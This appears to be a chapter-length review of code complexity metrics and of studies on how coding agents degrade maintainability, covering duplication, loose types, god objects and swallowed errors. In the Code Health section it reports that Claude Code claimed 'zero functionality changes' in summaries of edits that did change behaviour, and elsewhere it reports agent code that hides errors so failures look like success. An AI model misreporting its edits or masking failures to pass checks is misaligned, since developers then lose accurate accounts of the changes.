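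Suppose that `complete_order` and `can_ship` each have one caller and that the order counts as one shared data structure. `complete_order` has a fan-in of 7, counting its caller, the order and the five functions whose results it uses. Its fan-out is also 7, counting the order and the six functions it calls. Its score is therefore 10 × (7 × 7)² = 24,010. `can_ship` has a fan-in of 2 and a fan-out of 1, so its score is 10 × (2 × 1)² = 40. Most of this 600-fold gap comes from squaring, so it shouldn't be read as a 600-fold difference in difficulty.

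The formula can also penalise good structure. If six functions call the two-line `with_tax` function and use its result, its fan-in and fan-out are both 6 and it scores 2 × 36² = 2,592. Copying the tax calculation into all six callers removes that score and lowers the callers' scores, but the shop would then have to edit six lines when the tax rate changes.

To find these flows, a tool needs the whole program or at least every function that touches the same data. Henry and Kafura point out that designers can estimate the flows before anyone writes the code. When they applied the method to version 6 of the UNIX operating system, one data structure stood out because it connected 84 functions through 3,303 possible flows. It had so many partly because programmers used it to pass error codes between levels of the system.

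They then grouped the UNIX functions by the power of ten of their scores and compared the groups with a record of changes, many of them bug fixes. The rank correlation between a group's score and the share of its functions that needed changes was 0.94, and it rose to 0.98 when the score left out length. Both figures compare about six groups rather than individual functions, so they are less impressive than they look. Henry and Kafura concluded that length was not a reliable indicator, yet only 28% of the functions under 20 lines contained an error, against 78% of the longer ones. The function with the highest score had needed no change. Henry and Kafura considered it extremely hard to change, so a record of changes may miss code that programmers avoid.

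Later evidence was less favourable to information flow. Mens describes a 1990 study by Kitchenham in which line counts and branch counts were better at identifying code that was likely to change or contain faults. Fan-out was related to changes and faults, but fan-in was not. The fan-in result fits the `with_tax` example, since a function that many others call is often just small and useful.

### How the rankings compare

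| Metric | `complete_order` | `can_ship` |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 10 | 10 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 5 |
| Cognitive complexity | 0 | 4 |
| ABC size | 10 | 4 |
| Halstead volume | 185 | 102 |
| Data dependencies (DepDegree) | 15 | 4 |
| Information flow | 24,010 | 40 |

The two control-flow metrics rank `can_ship` as more complex, and the other four rank `complete_order` as more complex. Both rankings can be right because the metrics measure different things. A tester needs five cases to cover every path through `can_ship` and only one to cover `complete_order`. A programmer who wants to insert a new charge has more to check in `complete_order`. These functions were invented to show that the rankings can differ, and experiments are needed to find out which metrics predict the difficulty programmers actually have.

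### Mutable objects in Java

If state causes complexity, code with less changeable state might also have fewer branches. *The Impact of Mutability on Cyclomatic Complexity in Java* (Bagaev, Sabaev and colleagues, 2024) compared mutable and immutable classes in 862,446 Java files from 1,000 GitHub repositories. It classed a class as mutable if at least one instance field lacked the keyword `final`, and immutable otherwise. Mutable classes had an average cyclomatic complexity of 19.8 and a median of 5, compared with 6.5 and 2 for immutable classes.

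This correlation does not show that mutability causes complexity. A class's score is the sum of its functions' scores, so larger classes score higher, and the comparison does not adjust for size. Mutable classes often have a small function for changing each field, and each of these adds a point without adding a decision. A class with no fields counts as immutable, and many such classes may be very small. Programmers may also choose mutable classes for jobs that are already complicated.

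Bagaev and colleagues found almost no correlation between complexity and the share of a class's fields that were `final` (−0.02, or 0.0003 with static fields included). They infer that having any mutable field matters but having more of them does not. But the share is a poor measure of how much mutable state a class has, because a class with one mutable field and a class with twenty both have a share of zero if none of their fields are `final`. Some mutable classes were also grouped as immutable, because a `final` field can hold a list whose contents change, and a class can inherit mutable fields from another file.

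A stronger test would compare classes of similar size, or two versions of the same class, and measure how long people take to change them. Cyclomatic complexity doesn't count state, so even a perfect version of this study would show only that mutable classes have more branches, not that they are harder to understand.

### State that the metrics miss

All of these metrics work from the program's text, and some state is hard or impossible to find there. One problem is aliasing, where two names refer to the same object:

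```python
billing = order.address
billing.city = "Leeds"
```

The second line also changes `order.address.city`, so a parcel may go to the wrong city. A tool that treats each name as a separate variable would miss the link between this line and the code that prints the delivery label. More thorough tools analyze which names can refer to the same object, but in large programs they often can only report that two names possibly refer to the same one.

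State can also be stored outside the program. One function may save an order's status to a database and another may read it a week later. In the code, these are two database calls with text queries and no shared variable. Henry and Kafura's method could connect them only if someone told the tool that both use the same table. Similarly, if the tax rate is in a settings file, changing it alters every invoice without changing any metric's score.

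Timing adds further possibilities when parts of a program run at the same time. Two copies of the shop program may both read that one item is left in stock and both sell it. Each copy works correctly on its own, and the error depends on the order in which their steps run. Moseley and Marks point out that repeating a test of such a program with the same inputs and the same starting state may give a different result.

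Finally, the metrics don't measure whether names are accurate. If `can_ship` also charged the customer's card, the extra call would raise some of its scores, but no score would show that the name had become misleading. One of Weyuker's nine properties requires that renaming leave the score unchanged. Beyer and Häring accept that good names help people understand code, but argue that a measure based on the program's structure cannot assess them.

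## Whether complex code is harder to change, for people and for models

The metrics disagree about which of the two shop functions is more complex. To find out which scores are useful, researchers compare them with what happens when people or models work on the code. Most experiments with people test whether they understand a short piece of code, not whether they can change it. Programmers usually have to understand code before they can change it safely, so these experiments provide indirect evidence about maintainability.

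### Time, correct answers and ratings

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) is the largest comparison for cognitive complexity. It uses about 24,000 individual evaluations of 427 code snippets from ten earlier experiments. In those experiments, students and professionals predicted a snippet's output, answered questions about it, looked for a bug or rated how easy it was to understand.

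| Outcome | Experiments | Snippets | Average correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rating (higher means easier) | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

All four averages are in the expected direction, but cognitive complexity predicts how long people take much better than whether they answer correctly. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people spend longer on difficult code until they get the answer right. That seems plausible, and it would make time the more sensitive measure.

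The 0.54 probably overstates what the metric adds, because the analysis did not adjust for length, and longer snippets take longer to read and have more room for branches. Most of the snippets were also simple. Only two of the ten experiments included any that scored above 15, the default limit in SonarSource's SonarQube, so there is little evidence about functions that such a limit would reject. Muñoz Barón and colleagues therefore don't recommend a limit. According to Esposito and colleagues, a follow-up by Lavazza and colleagues compared cognitive with cyclomatic complexity and found that neither was clearly better.

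An earlier study by Scalabrino and colleagues had much less encouraging results. It tested 121 metrics on 50 Java functions with 63 professional developers. The metrics covered the code, its documentation and the developers' experience, but not cognitive complexity. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that only one of the 121 correlated with time, at 0.11, and eight correlated with ratings, the strongest at −0.13. A reanalysis by Trockman and colleagues found that combinations of metrics did somewhat better, though the effect was still small.

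Part of the gap between 0.11 and 0.54 may come from averaging. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged each snippet's results over everyone who read it, which removes the differences between readers and usually raises a correlation. This is reasonable for a team setting a complexity limit, since the team cares about the average reader, but the result is a weak guide to how long one particular programmer will need to understand a snippet.

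One study they review comes closer to measuring how hard code is to change. Feigenspan and colleagues gave graduate students maintenance tasks and found no correlation between the software measures they tested and the students' time or correctness.

### What brain measurements add

Time and ratings are indirect signs of mental effort, so some researchers measure brain activity while people read code. For *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021) scanned 19 people with functional MRI and analysed more than 41 metrics. The metrics explained programmers' thinking only to a limited degree. Code length drove readers' attention, and vocabulary size burdened their working memory. Halstead volume is calculated from length and vocabulary, neither of which cyclomatic complexity measures.

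An earlier scanning experiment by Peitek's group, with 16 students and 12 snippets, also supported metrics that measure more than branching. Higher DepDegree and Halstead scores were associated with more concentration, while higher cyclomatic complexity was associated with less. Twelve snippets are too few for a firm conclusion, and Muñoz Barón and colleagues found no correlation when they added cognitive complexity to the same data.

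Studies using EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, also show that complexity metrics can differ from programmers' mental effort. In *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, Hao, Hijazi and colleagues (2023) recorded 27 programmers and found that both cyclomatic and cognitive complexity deviated considerably from measured effort, which often did not rise steadily with the score. In *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference*, a study of 26 programmers, EEG signals agreed with the programmers' own ratings, while the metrics deviated from both for some programs. This agreement makes it less likely that the mismatch comes from errors in the EEG measurements.

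Names also matter, although the metrics ignore their meaning. *A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension* (Peitek, 2022) reports an experiment in which programmers with some experience took 55 seconds on average to understand snippets with meaningful names and 90 seconds when the names were scrambled. Novices took 76 and 97 seconds. A team that lowers its complexity scores by splitting a function into five badly named ones could therefore make the code harder to understand.

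### LM-CC, a metric that uses a model's uncertainty

The code that is hard for language models may differ from the code that is hard for people. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models* by giving the model DeepSeek-V3 three kinds of task: repairing a faulty program (271 problems), translating Python into C (535) and predicting a program's output (162). They then calculated the partial correlation between each metric and the model's success, which is the correlation that remains after removing the effect of code length.

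No standard metric predicted success on all three tasks. Cyclomatic complexity had a significant partial correlation with success on translation (−0.73) and output prediction (−0.67), as did Halstead difficulty with success on repair (−0.93) and translation (−0.70). Cognitive complexity had no significant partial correlation with success on any of the tasks.

Xie and colleagues proposed a new metric, LM-CC, that takes the model's uncertainty into account. The calculation has five steps:

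1. Remove the comments.
2. Run a language model over the code and measure how uncertain it is about each token, which is a word, symbol or piece of a word. The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible token. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and rises as it spreads its guesses more evenly.
3. Start a new unit wherever entropy exceeds a threshold, and also at structural boundaries such as the end of a loop or function.
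4. Arrange the units in a tree, using indentation, so that code inside an `if` is one level below it.
5. Add up the scores of all the units:

LM-CC = Σ (0.8 b + 0.2 d)

Here b is the number of units directly inside a unit and d is its level in the tree. Every unit except the top one is directly inside exactly one other, so the b values add up to the number of units minus one. In effect, each unit adds 0.8 points plus 0.2 for every level, so a unit at level 6 counts twice as much as one at level 1.

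This makes the penalty for nesting fairly mild. Xie and colleagues compare `if`/`else` statements in a row with the same number nested. Their count of units, which leaves out the boundaries that come from uncertainty, is 40.2 for ten statements in a row and 42.2 for ten nested. For twenty statements, the scores are 80.2 and 124.2. Cyclomatic complexity is the same for both arrangements.

LM-CC's partial correlations with success were −0.93 for repair, −0.97 for translation and −0.92 for output prediction. Correlations this high are rare in research on code, and much of their size comes from how they were calculated. Xie and colleagues sorted the problems by score, divided them into about ten groups and correlated the groups' typical scores with their average success. They tried nine, ten and eleven groups and reported the strongest significant result. Averaging hides the variation within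 each group, so these figures don't show that LM-CC can predict whether a model will fail on a particular program. They also chose the weight of 0.8 because it worked well on the same three tasks.

The small number of groups also weakens the comparison with older metrics. With about ten data points, a partial correlation has to reach roughly 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship between cognitive complexity and success.

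Xie and colleagues then tested whether lowering LM-CC helps. They had a model rewrite programs to be easier to read, and kept the versions with a lower LM-CC but the same cyclomatic complexity. The rewritten programs also had to pass their original tests or, for bug-repair tasks, still fail them.

| Task | Programs | LM-CC before and after | Solved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 58 | 77.7 → 72.5 | 13.4% → 16.2% |
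| Translation | 99 | 45.9 → 40.9 | 42.2% → 46.5% |
| Output prediction | 60 | 12.9 → 9.4 | 97.8% → 98.3% |

The reported 20.9% relative gain in repair amounts to fewer than two extra programs out of 58, and the gain in translation is about four out of 99. The rewriting may also have shortened the code or improved its names, since the instructions asked for readability in general. The experiment therefore suggests that more readable code helps a model a little, but it doesn't show that the drop in LM-CC caused the gains.

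### HECATE and the history of real projects

Repairing or translating one short program is quite different from maintaining a project for years. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used the records of real projects. They studied applications that call a language model as they run and are partly controlled by written prompts. They applied their tool, HECATE, which calculates 52 metrics of the code, the prompts and the links between them, to 118 components from 18 open-source repositories.

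The 52 metrics were compared with three counts from each component's history: how many of its elements needed fixing at least twice, in how many different months it changed, and how many people changed it. Ten metrics had a significant correlation with all three counts after the effect of length was removed.

| Metric | Average partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Distinct attributes with names like `memory`, `state` or `history` | 0.40 |
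| Places that call a language model | 0.38 |
| Distinct attributes used at run time | 0.33 |
| Methods a class defines or calls | 0.30 |
| Halstead volume | 0.24 |
| Cyclomatic complexity (did not pass) | 0.06 |

Cyclomatic complexity had a correlation of 0.39 before the adjustment for length, so nearly all of its apparent predictive power came from longer components having more branches.

The top result seems to support Moseley and Marks's view that state is the main cause of complexity, but other results from the same test don't. HECATE also counted attributes that the code both writes and reads, which is a closer match to changeable state, and that count had a correlation of −0.12. The correlation for a broader count of state variables was −0.11. Xu and colleagues conclude that the important factor is breadth, the number of distinct things a component has to manage.

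Another possible explanation is that people work more often on central components, and a component that holds the application's memory and calls the model in many places is probably central. The numbers of authors and active months therefore measure attention as much as difficulty. Repeated fixes are a better sign of difficulty, and they had a correlation of 0.45 with the memory count and 0.19 with cyclomatic complexity.

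Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 20 components from six other repositories. The memory count again had a correlation of 0.40 and the run-time attribute count had one of 0.44, while the correlation for cyclomatic complexity became negative. The two positive results are encouraging, but correlations of that size can occur by chance among 20 components.

### Code Health and broken refactorings

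In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more likely to break low-quality code. They measured quality with Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates from the code smells in a file. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which benefits if customers believe the score matters for AI.

Their data set was 5,000 Python solutions to programming contest problems, each 60 to 120 lines long and with at least one smell. Half scored 9 or more, which CodeScene calls healthy. The most common smells were nested control flow and high cyclomatic complexity, so the study largely tested how models handle tangled control flow. The models had to refactor each file, improving its structure without changing what it does, and the researchers then ran the file's tests.

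| Model | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 54% | 63% |
| Gemma | 44% | 59% |
| GLM | 40% | 50% |
| GPT (gpt-oss-20b) | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen | 19% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

All five medium-sized models broke significantly fewer healthy files than unhealthy ones. For Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the differences were not significant. The researchers ran these two on only 1,000 files because of the price, and the result for Sonnet is consistent with a breakage rate for healthy files anywhere from 7 percentage points lower to 2 points higher. Claude Code was safer partly because it attempted less. In most cases it renamed variables and tidied the layout, which left the Code Health score unchanged.

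Even for the medium-sized models, the Code Health score was poor at predicting which files would break. Simple prediction models that combined it with file length and the language model's average uncertainty reached an AUC of about 0.55. AUC is the chance that a prediction model ranks a random broken file as riskier than a random intact one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Code Health contributed more to these predictions than length or uncertainty did. A team could reasonably use it to choose which parts of a large codebase need closer review, but not to decide whether a particular edit is safe.

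### Whether cheap rewriting makes complexity unimportant

If models maintain the code, it may not matter much that people find it hard to read. A model can read a long function in seconds and rewrite a module from scratch when it becomes too tangled. Technical debt would then shrink as changes take less work.

The Code Health results give this argument some support, because the gap between healthy and unhealthy files was smallest for the most capable systems. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so current models may handle files like these better. For a small function with an obvious job, such as turning a month number into a name, regenerating the code is probably fine.

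However, contest solutions are unusually easy to replace, because each is a single file with a precise description and thorough tests. Most business code has requirements that nobody wrote down. The `can_ship` function refuses orders over 30 kilograms, perhaps because the shop's courier does. If someone asks an agent for a new function that "decides whether we can ship an order", the limit disappears unless a test or document mentions it. Requirements can also span modules. If a regenerated payment module records an order as `"complete"` instead of `"paid"`, `can_ship` will reject every order, even though both modules may pass their own tests.

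Borg and colleagues' experiment also shows roughly how often rewriting loses behaviour. Even with the full original code, Sonnet 4.5 broke about one file in seven and Claude Code about one in twenty. Claude Code sometimes wrote "zero functionality changes" in its summaries when it had changed what the code did. If each file has an independent 5% chance of breaking, rewriting twenty files will break at least one 64% of the time. The researchers had stopped Claude Code from running commands, so it could not test its work as agents normally do. Testing would catch many of these errors, but only in behaviour that the tests cover. A model that works from a short description has less information than one that refactors existing code, so it would probably lose more behaviour.

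Code that takes more reading also fills more of a model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Xie and colleagues cite research in which models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long context. In SlopCodeBench, the cost of each step rises as agents keep extending their own code. Lower prices would reduce this cost but wouldn't stop a model from missing relevant information.

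Replacing a module also requires knowing how it connects to the rest of the code. In the UNIX code that Henry and Kafura studied, one data structure connected 84 functions, and anyone who replaced one of those functions would have had to check how the others depended on it. Regeneration is safest when a module has few connections and a clear purpose, so it works best on code that is already maintainable.

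None of these experiments tracked what happened after a model regenerated a module inside a large system, so the argument that models can easily rewrite code remains largely untested. The closest evidence comes from CodeThread, which compared follow-up changes and found that an agent could fail to change agent-written code even though it had succeeded with the human-written version. That counts against the idea that a capable model can work equally well with any code that passes its tests.

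People also remain responsible for what the software does. If the shop charges the wrong tax, someone has to explain the error to customers and the tax office, and decide whether the proposed fix is safe. A model can explain the code to them, but they may need to check its explanation against the code, as Claude Code's mistaken summaries show. This takes longer when the code is harder for a person to understand, even if a model wrote all of it.

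## How agents produce duplication, inconsistent types and brittle structure

Most of those experiments started from code that was already easy or hard to work with. When agents maintain a project, the code becomes hard to work with through many small changes that each pass their tests. In the documented cases, agents duplicate existing code, represent one concept with several types, keep adding cases to the same function or object, or catch errors and hide them.

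### Duplicated code

Suppose the shop program already has a function that tidies a postcode before storing an order. An agent adding a refund page writes a second function that tidies postcodes for order searches.

```python
# addresses.py, already in the project
def clean_postcode(text):
    return text.replace(" ", "").upper()

# refunds.py, written by the agent
def normalise_postcode(value):
    parts = value.strip().split(" ")
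    return "".join(parts).upper()
```

Both functions turn "ls1 4ap" into "LS14AP". But if a customer pastes in a postcode with a tab after it, only the new one removes the tab, so the refund page can't find the order.

Both functions have a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0, so no limit on either score would stop this change. A clone detector that compares text would probably miss the pair too, because the functions share so few words. Researchers call code with the same behaviour but different text a Type-4 clone. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents produce more of these clones than human developers do, but that reviewers were less negative about the agents' pull requests.

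The dashboard in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* also had a duplicate like this, in addition to its three almost identical route files. Two of its pages shared the code that requests data for a chosen chat space and date range. An agent then added a third page and wrote a new version of the request for it. The programmer found the duplicate by having a model read the code with detailed prompts about modularity. In an earlier review, a model was given only counts of imports and calls, and it mostly flagged files that were highly connected for good reasons.

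*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Doernenburg had agents add support for GitLab, a code-hosting service, to CCMenu, a Mac app that shows whether software builds have succeeded. CCMenu already had functions for constructing web addresses, but the agents rewrote that logic in several places. The copies often left out less obvious features, such as the option to use a different base address for testing.

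### Whether agents find the code they duplicate

The usual explanation for duplication is that the agent never found the existing function. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested this with RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 chains of five programming tasks in five Python libraries. Each task has a reference solution that calls certain existing functions, some from the library and others from earlier tasks in the chain. The benchmark records whether the agent opened each function and whether its new code calls it. Four models, each running in two agent programs, made 3,000 task attempts in total.

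The usual explanation is partly right for library functions. Agents opened 83.6% of the relevant functions on the first task but only 35.4% on the fifth, and they were more likely to call functions they had opened.

It is unclear why agents rewrote their own functions, since the task descriptions listed these functions and encouraged agents to reuse them. Agents opened at least 98.9% of them but called only 67% to 86%, depending on the model and agent program. Reading a single line of a function counts as opening it, so some of this reading may have been superficial.

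Ma and colleagues count a function as rewritten if the new code calls at least 80% of the functions that the original calls, but not the original itself. This method can find copies that share little text, but it only covers functions that make at least three such calls, so it would miss the postcode pair. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained a rewritten function, while the share of tests passed had barely changed.

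They then varied what the task description told one model, Qwen3.7-plus, about its earlier functions. The functions themselves stayed in the project throughout.

| Information about earlier functions | Own functions reused | Chains with a rewritten function (average over the five tasks) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 65.1% | 72.4% |
| List of names, inputs and behaviour | 67.8% | 46.7% | 71.9% |
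| Full source code | 29.2% | 70.7% | 70.2% |

Giving the model the full source code did not make it reuse more of the functions in that code. The list, unlike the source code, came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may account for much of the difference. But with the list, the model opened only about half as many files as it did with no information, and its reuse of library functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%.

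### One concept with several types

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript so that a type checker can catch misused values before the program runs. Declaring a value as `any` turns off most of this checking for that value.

```typescript
type Order = { id: string; total: number };

function isFree(order: Order) {
  return order.total === 0;
}

function isLarge(order: any) {
  return order.total > 500;
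}
```

If a programmer renames `total` to `grandTotal` throughout the `Order` type and the data, the type checker reports an error in `isFree` but not in `isLarge`, which now returns false for every order. The two functions have the same cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and ABC size. A linter can flag each `any`, as one of the dashboard's rules did.

In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) compared 545 agent and 269 human pull requests that made type-related changes to TypeScript projects. They found the pull requests by searching a public data set for type-related patterns and then having a language model check the matches. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 for people's. Agents also made more use of assertions that tell the type checker to accept a value without proof that it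 has the right type or exists.

The ninefold gap may overstate the difference because it compares additions per pull request rather than per line, and longer pull requests have more places to put an `any`. The number added also varied widely between pull requests. The standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's d) was 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 6, so a minority of agent pull requests probably added most of the `any`s. Cursor added about 2.5 for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

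Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%. They accepted 25.3% of the human ones and rejected 2.6%, leaving about 72% undecided. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the human ones. Lee and colleagues take the agents' higher overall acceptance rate as a possible sign that reviewers are missing technical debt, but that comparison includes the undecided pull requests.

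Types can become inconsistent even in code that never uses `any`. Some of CCMenu's requests don't need an access token, so the existing code declares the token as optional, and Swift, the app's programming language, makes programmers handle the case where it is missing. In the GitLab version, the agent declared the token as required in the functions that build requests. When later code passed an optional token to one of these functions, the compiler rejected it. Doernenburg pasted the error message into the agent, which changed the call to replace a missing token with an empty string (`apiToken ?? ""`).

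The code then compiled, but the program had two ways to represent a missing token, and every call to these functions needed the same workaround. The better fix was to make the token optional by adding one question mark to each function's declaration. The compiler had caught the first inconsistency but not the second, because an empty string is a valid string. The dashboard's half-used object for request parameters was a larger example of the same problem.

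Windsurf with Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the token change in mid-2025. Doernenburg later tried Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and found that its code was better and needed less rework, but was still not of high quality.

### Functions and objects that keep growing

k10s is a terminal program for monitoring Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Its programmer built it with Claude over seven months and 234 commits, then went back to writing code by hand. According to *You can't review your way out of a god object* (2026), the main file had reached 1,690 lines. One object held the interface, the connection to Kubernetes, the navigation history and the cached data. Programmers call an object that does this many jobs a god object. A 500-line update function had 110 cases, and the programmer discovered the state of the code only after a new feature broke live updates in several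 views.

k10s also stored table rows as plain lists and identified each column by its position. In the shop program, that would look like this:

```python
# order number, city, total, tax
row = ["A-1041", "Leeds", 48.00, 8.00]
tax = row[3]
```

If someone later inserts a delivery charge before the tax, `row[3]` becomes the delivery charge and the program reports the wrong tax without raising an error. Code that used a name, such as `row.tax`, would still work.

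A limit of 10 on cyclomatic complexity would have flagged the update function when it had about ten cases. Cognitive complexity might have missed it for longer, because a switch adds only one point. Neither metric measures how many jobs an object does, although counting its fields would have shown the growth. The scores also don't distinguish `row[3]` from `row.tax`, so a team would need a separate rule to flag numeric indexes.

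Reviewing each change was unlikely to catch the problem, because a typical change added one field or one case and looked reasonable by itself. This argument seems right, although the article's author has an interest in it, having built a tool that checks such counts. But human-written projects also develop god objects, and k10s has no human-written version for comparison.

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, directly compared AI-written and human-written code on much smaller programs. They asked five models to solve 90 programming contest problems in Python, took one human solution to each problem, and ran a smell detector on all the solutions. Each model received a one-line prompt and, separately, a longer structured prompt.

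| Model | Overlong functions, one-line prompt | Overlong functions, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

The human solutions contained only one overlong function. They also had four cases of a code smell that none of the models produced, a class-level variable that only some of the class's functions use. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the human solutions were all known to work, while the models had no chance to test and revise theirs. The stronger models wrote more long functions partly because they attempted hard problems in full, while smaller models often gave short answers that didn't work.

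In a second experiment, MetaGPT built 20 complete applications using several agents with roles such as architect and engineer. Common code smells included functions with too many branches, classes that did too much, and repeated calls to the same library instead of a helper function. The agents split the code into separate files as instructed, but often scattered related behaviour across them.

Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between an application's lines of code and its number of architectural smells, and concluded that quality collapses as agents write more code. That conclusion is too strong, because larger programs usually have more smells anyway. They would need to show that smells per line rise with size, and preferably that this happens less in human-written applications.

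### Errors that the code hides

This function checks how many of an item the shop has left:

```python
def stock_left(item):
    try:
        return warehouse.count(item)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the warehouse system goes down, the shop shows every item as sold out, and nobody sees an error. Tests that use a working warehouse system will still pass.

*AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, describes a consistent pattern in which the code catches every kind of error and returns a value that makes a failure look like a success. The dashboard had a related problem. It fell back to mock data if a user had not logged in, and the code for this was in a component that was only supposed to connect the program's modules, where someone adding a new route could easily have missed it.

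Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity would stay the same if the handler reported the error properly. A linter can flag handlers that catch every exception, but it can't determine whether 0 is a sensible answer when the warehouse doesn't respond.

### Problems that developers report

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists 87 types of problem that developers attribute to AI-written code. The researchers searched GitHub for commit messages that blamed an AI tool for a fault and read all 914 matches. They kept 230, after removing 485 that were irrelevant and 199 that were duplicates or no longer available. They also analysed 299 ChatGPT conversations in which the model had apologised or admitted a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

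Incorrect behaviour accounted for 38.8% of the reported problems, while maintainability and readability accounted for 11.8%. Maintainability problems may be underreported, because people usually complain in a commit message or a chat when something visibly fails, and a duplicate can go unnoticed for months. In the interviews, 95% of participants mentioned maintainability or readability, but the interviewers had asked about the main categories. Half of the participants mentioned duplication, which the interviewers had not specifically asked about.

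In one of the conversations, the model reimplemented a viewer that already existed in the project. In another, a developer asked for a refactoring, and the model shortened a function's long parameter list but made the function too long.

Developers in the study reported 44 cases in which the code failed to handle an unusual input, such as missing data, and 13 cases of inadequate error handling or checks. These reports give little support to the idea that hidden errors are the main problem with error handling. Either models leave out useful checks more often than they hide errors, or developers notice missing checks more easily than hidden errors.

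### What causes these problems

Limited context is the best-tested explanation. RepoReuse supports it for library functions, which agents opened less often in later tasks. But even when the task description included its own source code, Qwen3.7-plus usually rewrote its functions or worked around them, so limited context can't be the whole cause. Tufano and colleagues attributed 116 problems to the model, including 28 in which it lost track of a long conversation. They inferred these causes by reading conversations and interviews, and most of the problems did not concern maintainability.

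The idea that training rewards passing tests at the expense of good structure is still conjecture. *AIRA* suggests that AI-written code hides errors because a crash is the worst visible outcome, and Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize successful compilation over sound types. Both infer the cause from the finished code. In the RepoReuse experiment with Qwen3.7-plus, the share of tests the model passed barely changed, while how often it reused its own functions varied widely. A reward based only on tests would therefore do little to discourage duplication, but this doesn't show that such a reward causes it. Models also learn from human code, which contains many duplicates and catch-all error handlers. A proper test would train the same model with and without a reward for reusing code.

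Tests of whether better prompts help have had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues conclude that detailed prompts don't improve structure, but their experiments are weak evidence for this. The structured prompt for the contest problems mostly specified the output format, and it required the core logic to be in a single function, which may have encouraged long functions. The more detailed prompts for MetaGPT added features, not design advice. In Zhu and colleagues' preliminary trials, agents often put everything in one script or class until the prompts included instructions to split it up, which suggests that prompts can improve structure. In RepoReuse, reuse more than doubled when the prompt listed existing functions and encouraged their use.

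But agents don't always follow such instructions. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined how agents add logging, the messages a program records about what it is doing. Explicit instructions about logging were rare (4.7%), and agents failed to follow constructive ones 67% of the time.

Another possible cause is that people ask for too many features. Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, argues that programmers used to be more disciplined because code took so long to write. A programmer would drop an odd idea that needed a week of work, but an agent may finish it in an hour, so the software gains features that don't fit together. This is an opinion that nobody has tested here, but it fits k10s, whose programmer decided little of the design in advance and added features one prompt at a time. If Willison is right, more capable agents could make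 the problem worse by making features even quicker to add.

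## What happens when agents keep extending their own code

k10s got worse one feature at a time, but nobody measured its code along the way. SlopCodeBench puts agents through a similar process and measures the code after every step. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and has to extend the program it has written so far. An earlier version had only 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, so older accounts of the benchmark give different results.

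A specification describes only the commands or web requests the program accepts and the output it returns. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. After each checkpoint the researchers clear the session, so the agent keeps the code but loses the conversation that produced it. The agent has no access to the tests or to the requirements of later checkpoints.

In SlopCodeBench, the agent has to work around its earlier design decisions or redo them. Most coding benchmarks start each task from code that people wrote, so a poor design decision in one task has no effect on the next.

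### A search tool in five steps

One problem asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. The first three checkpoints are:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which is a compact description of a pattern of characters.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too, and let each search rule apply to chosen languages.
3. Search for code with a given structure. For example, the pattern `print($X)` should match any call to `print` with one value in the brackets.

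The fourth and fifth checkpoints add ways to select code by type (such as every string), automatic fixes, a way to handle conflicting fixes, and support for more languages.

Early decisions start to matter at the third checkpoint. The first two only require the tool to treat a file as a series of characters, but the third adds structural search, which has to parse the code. An agent that wrote a single text-search function can either redesign it or add a branch for the new kind of rule. In one solution, the function that finds matches had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. It branched on the kind of rule at the top and then checked the kind again inside its loops.

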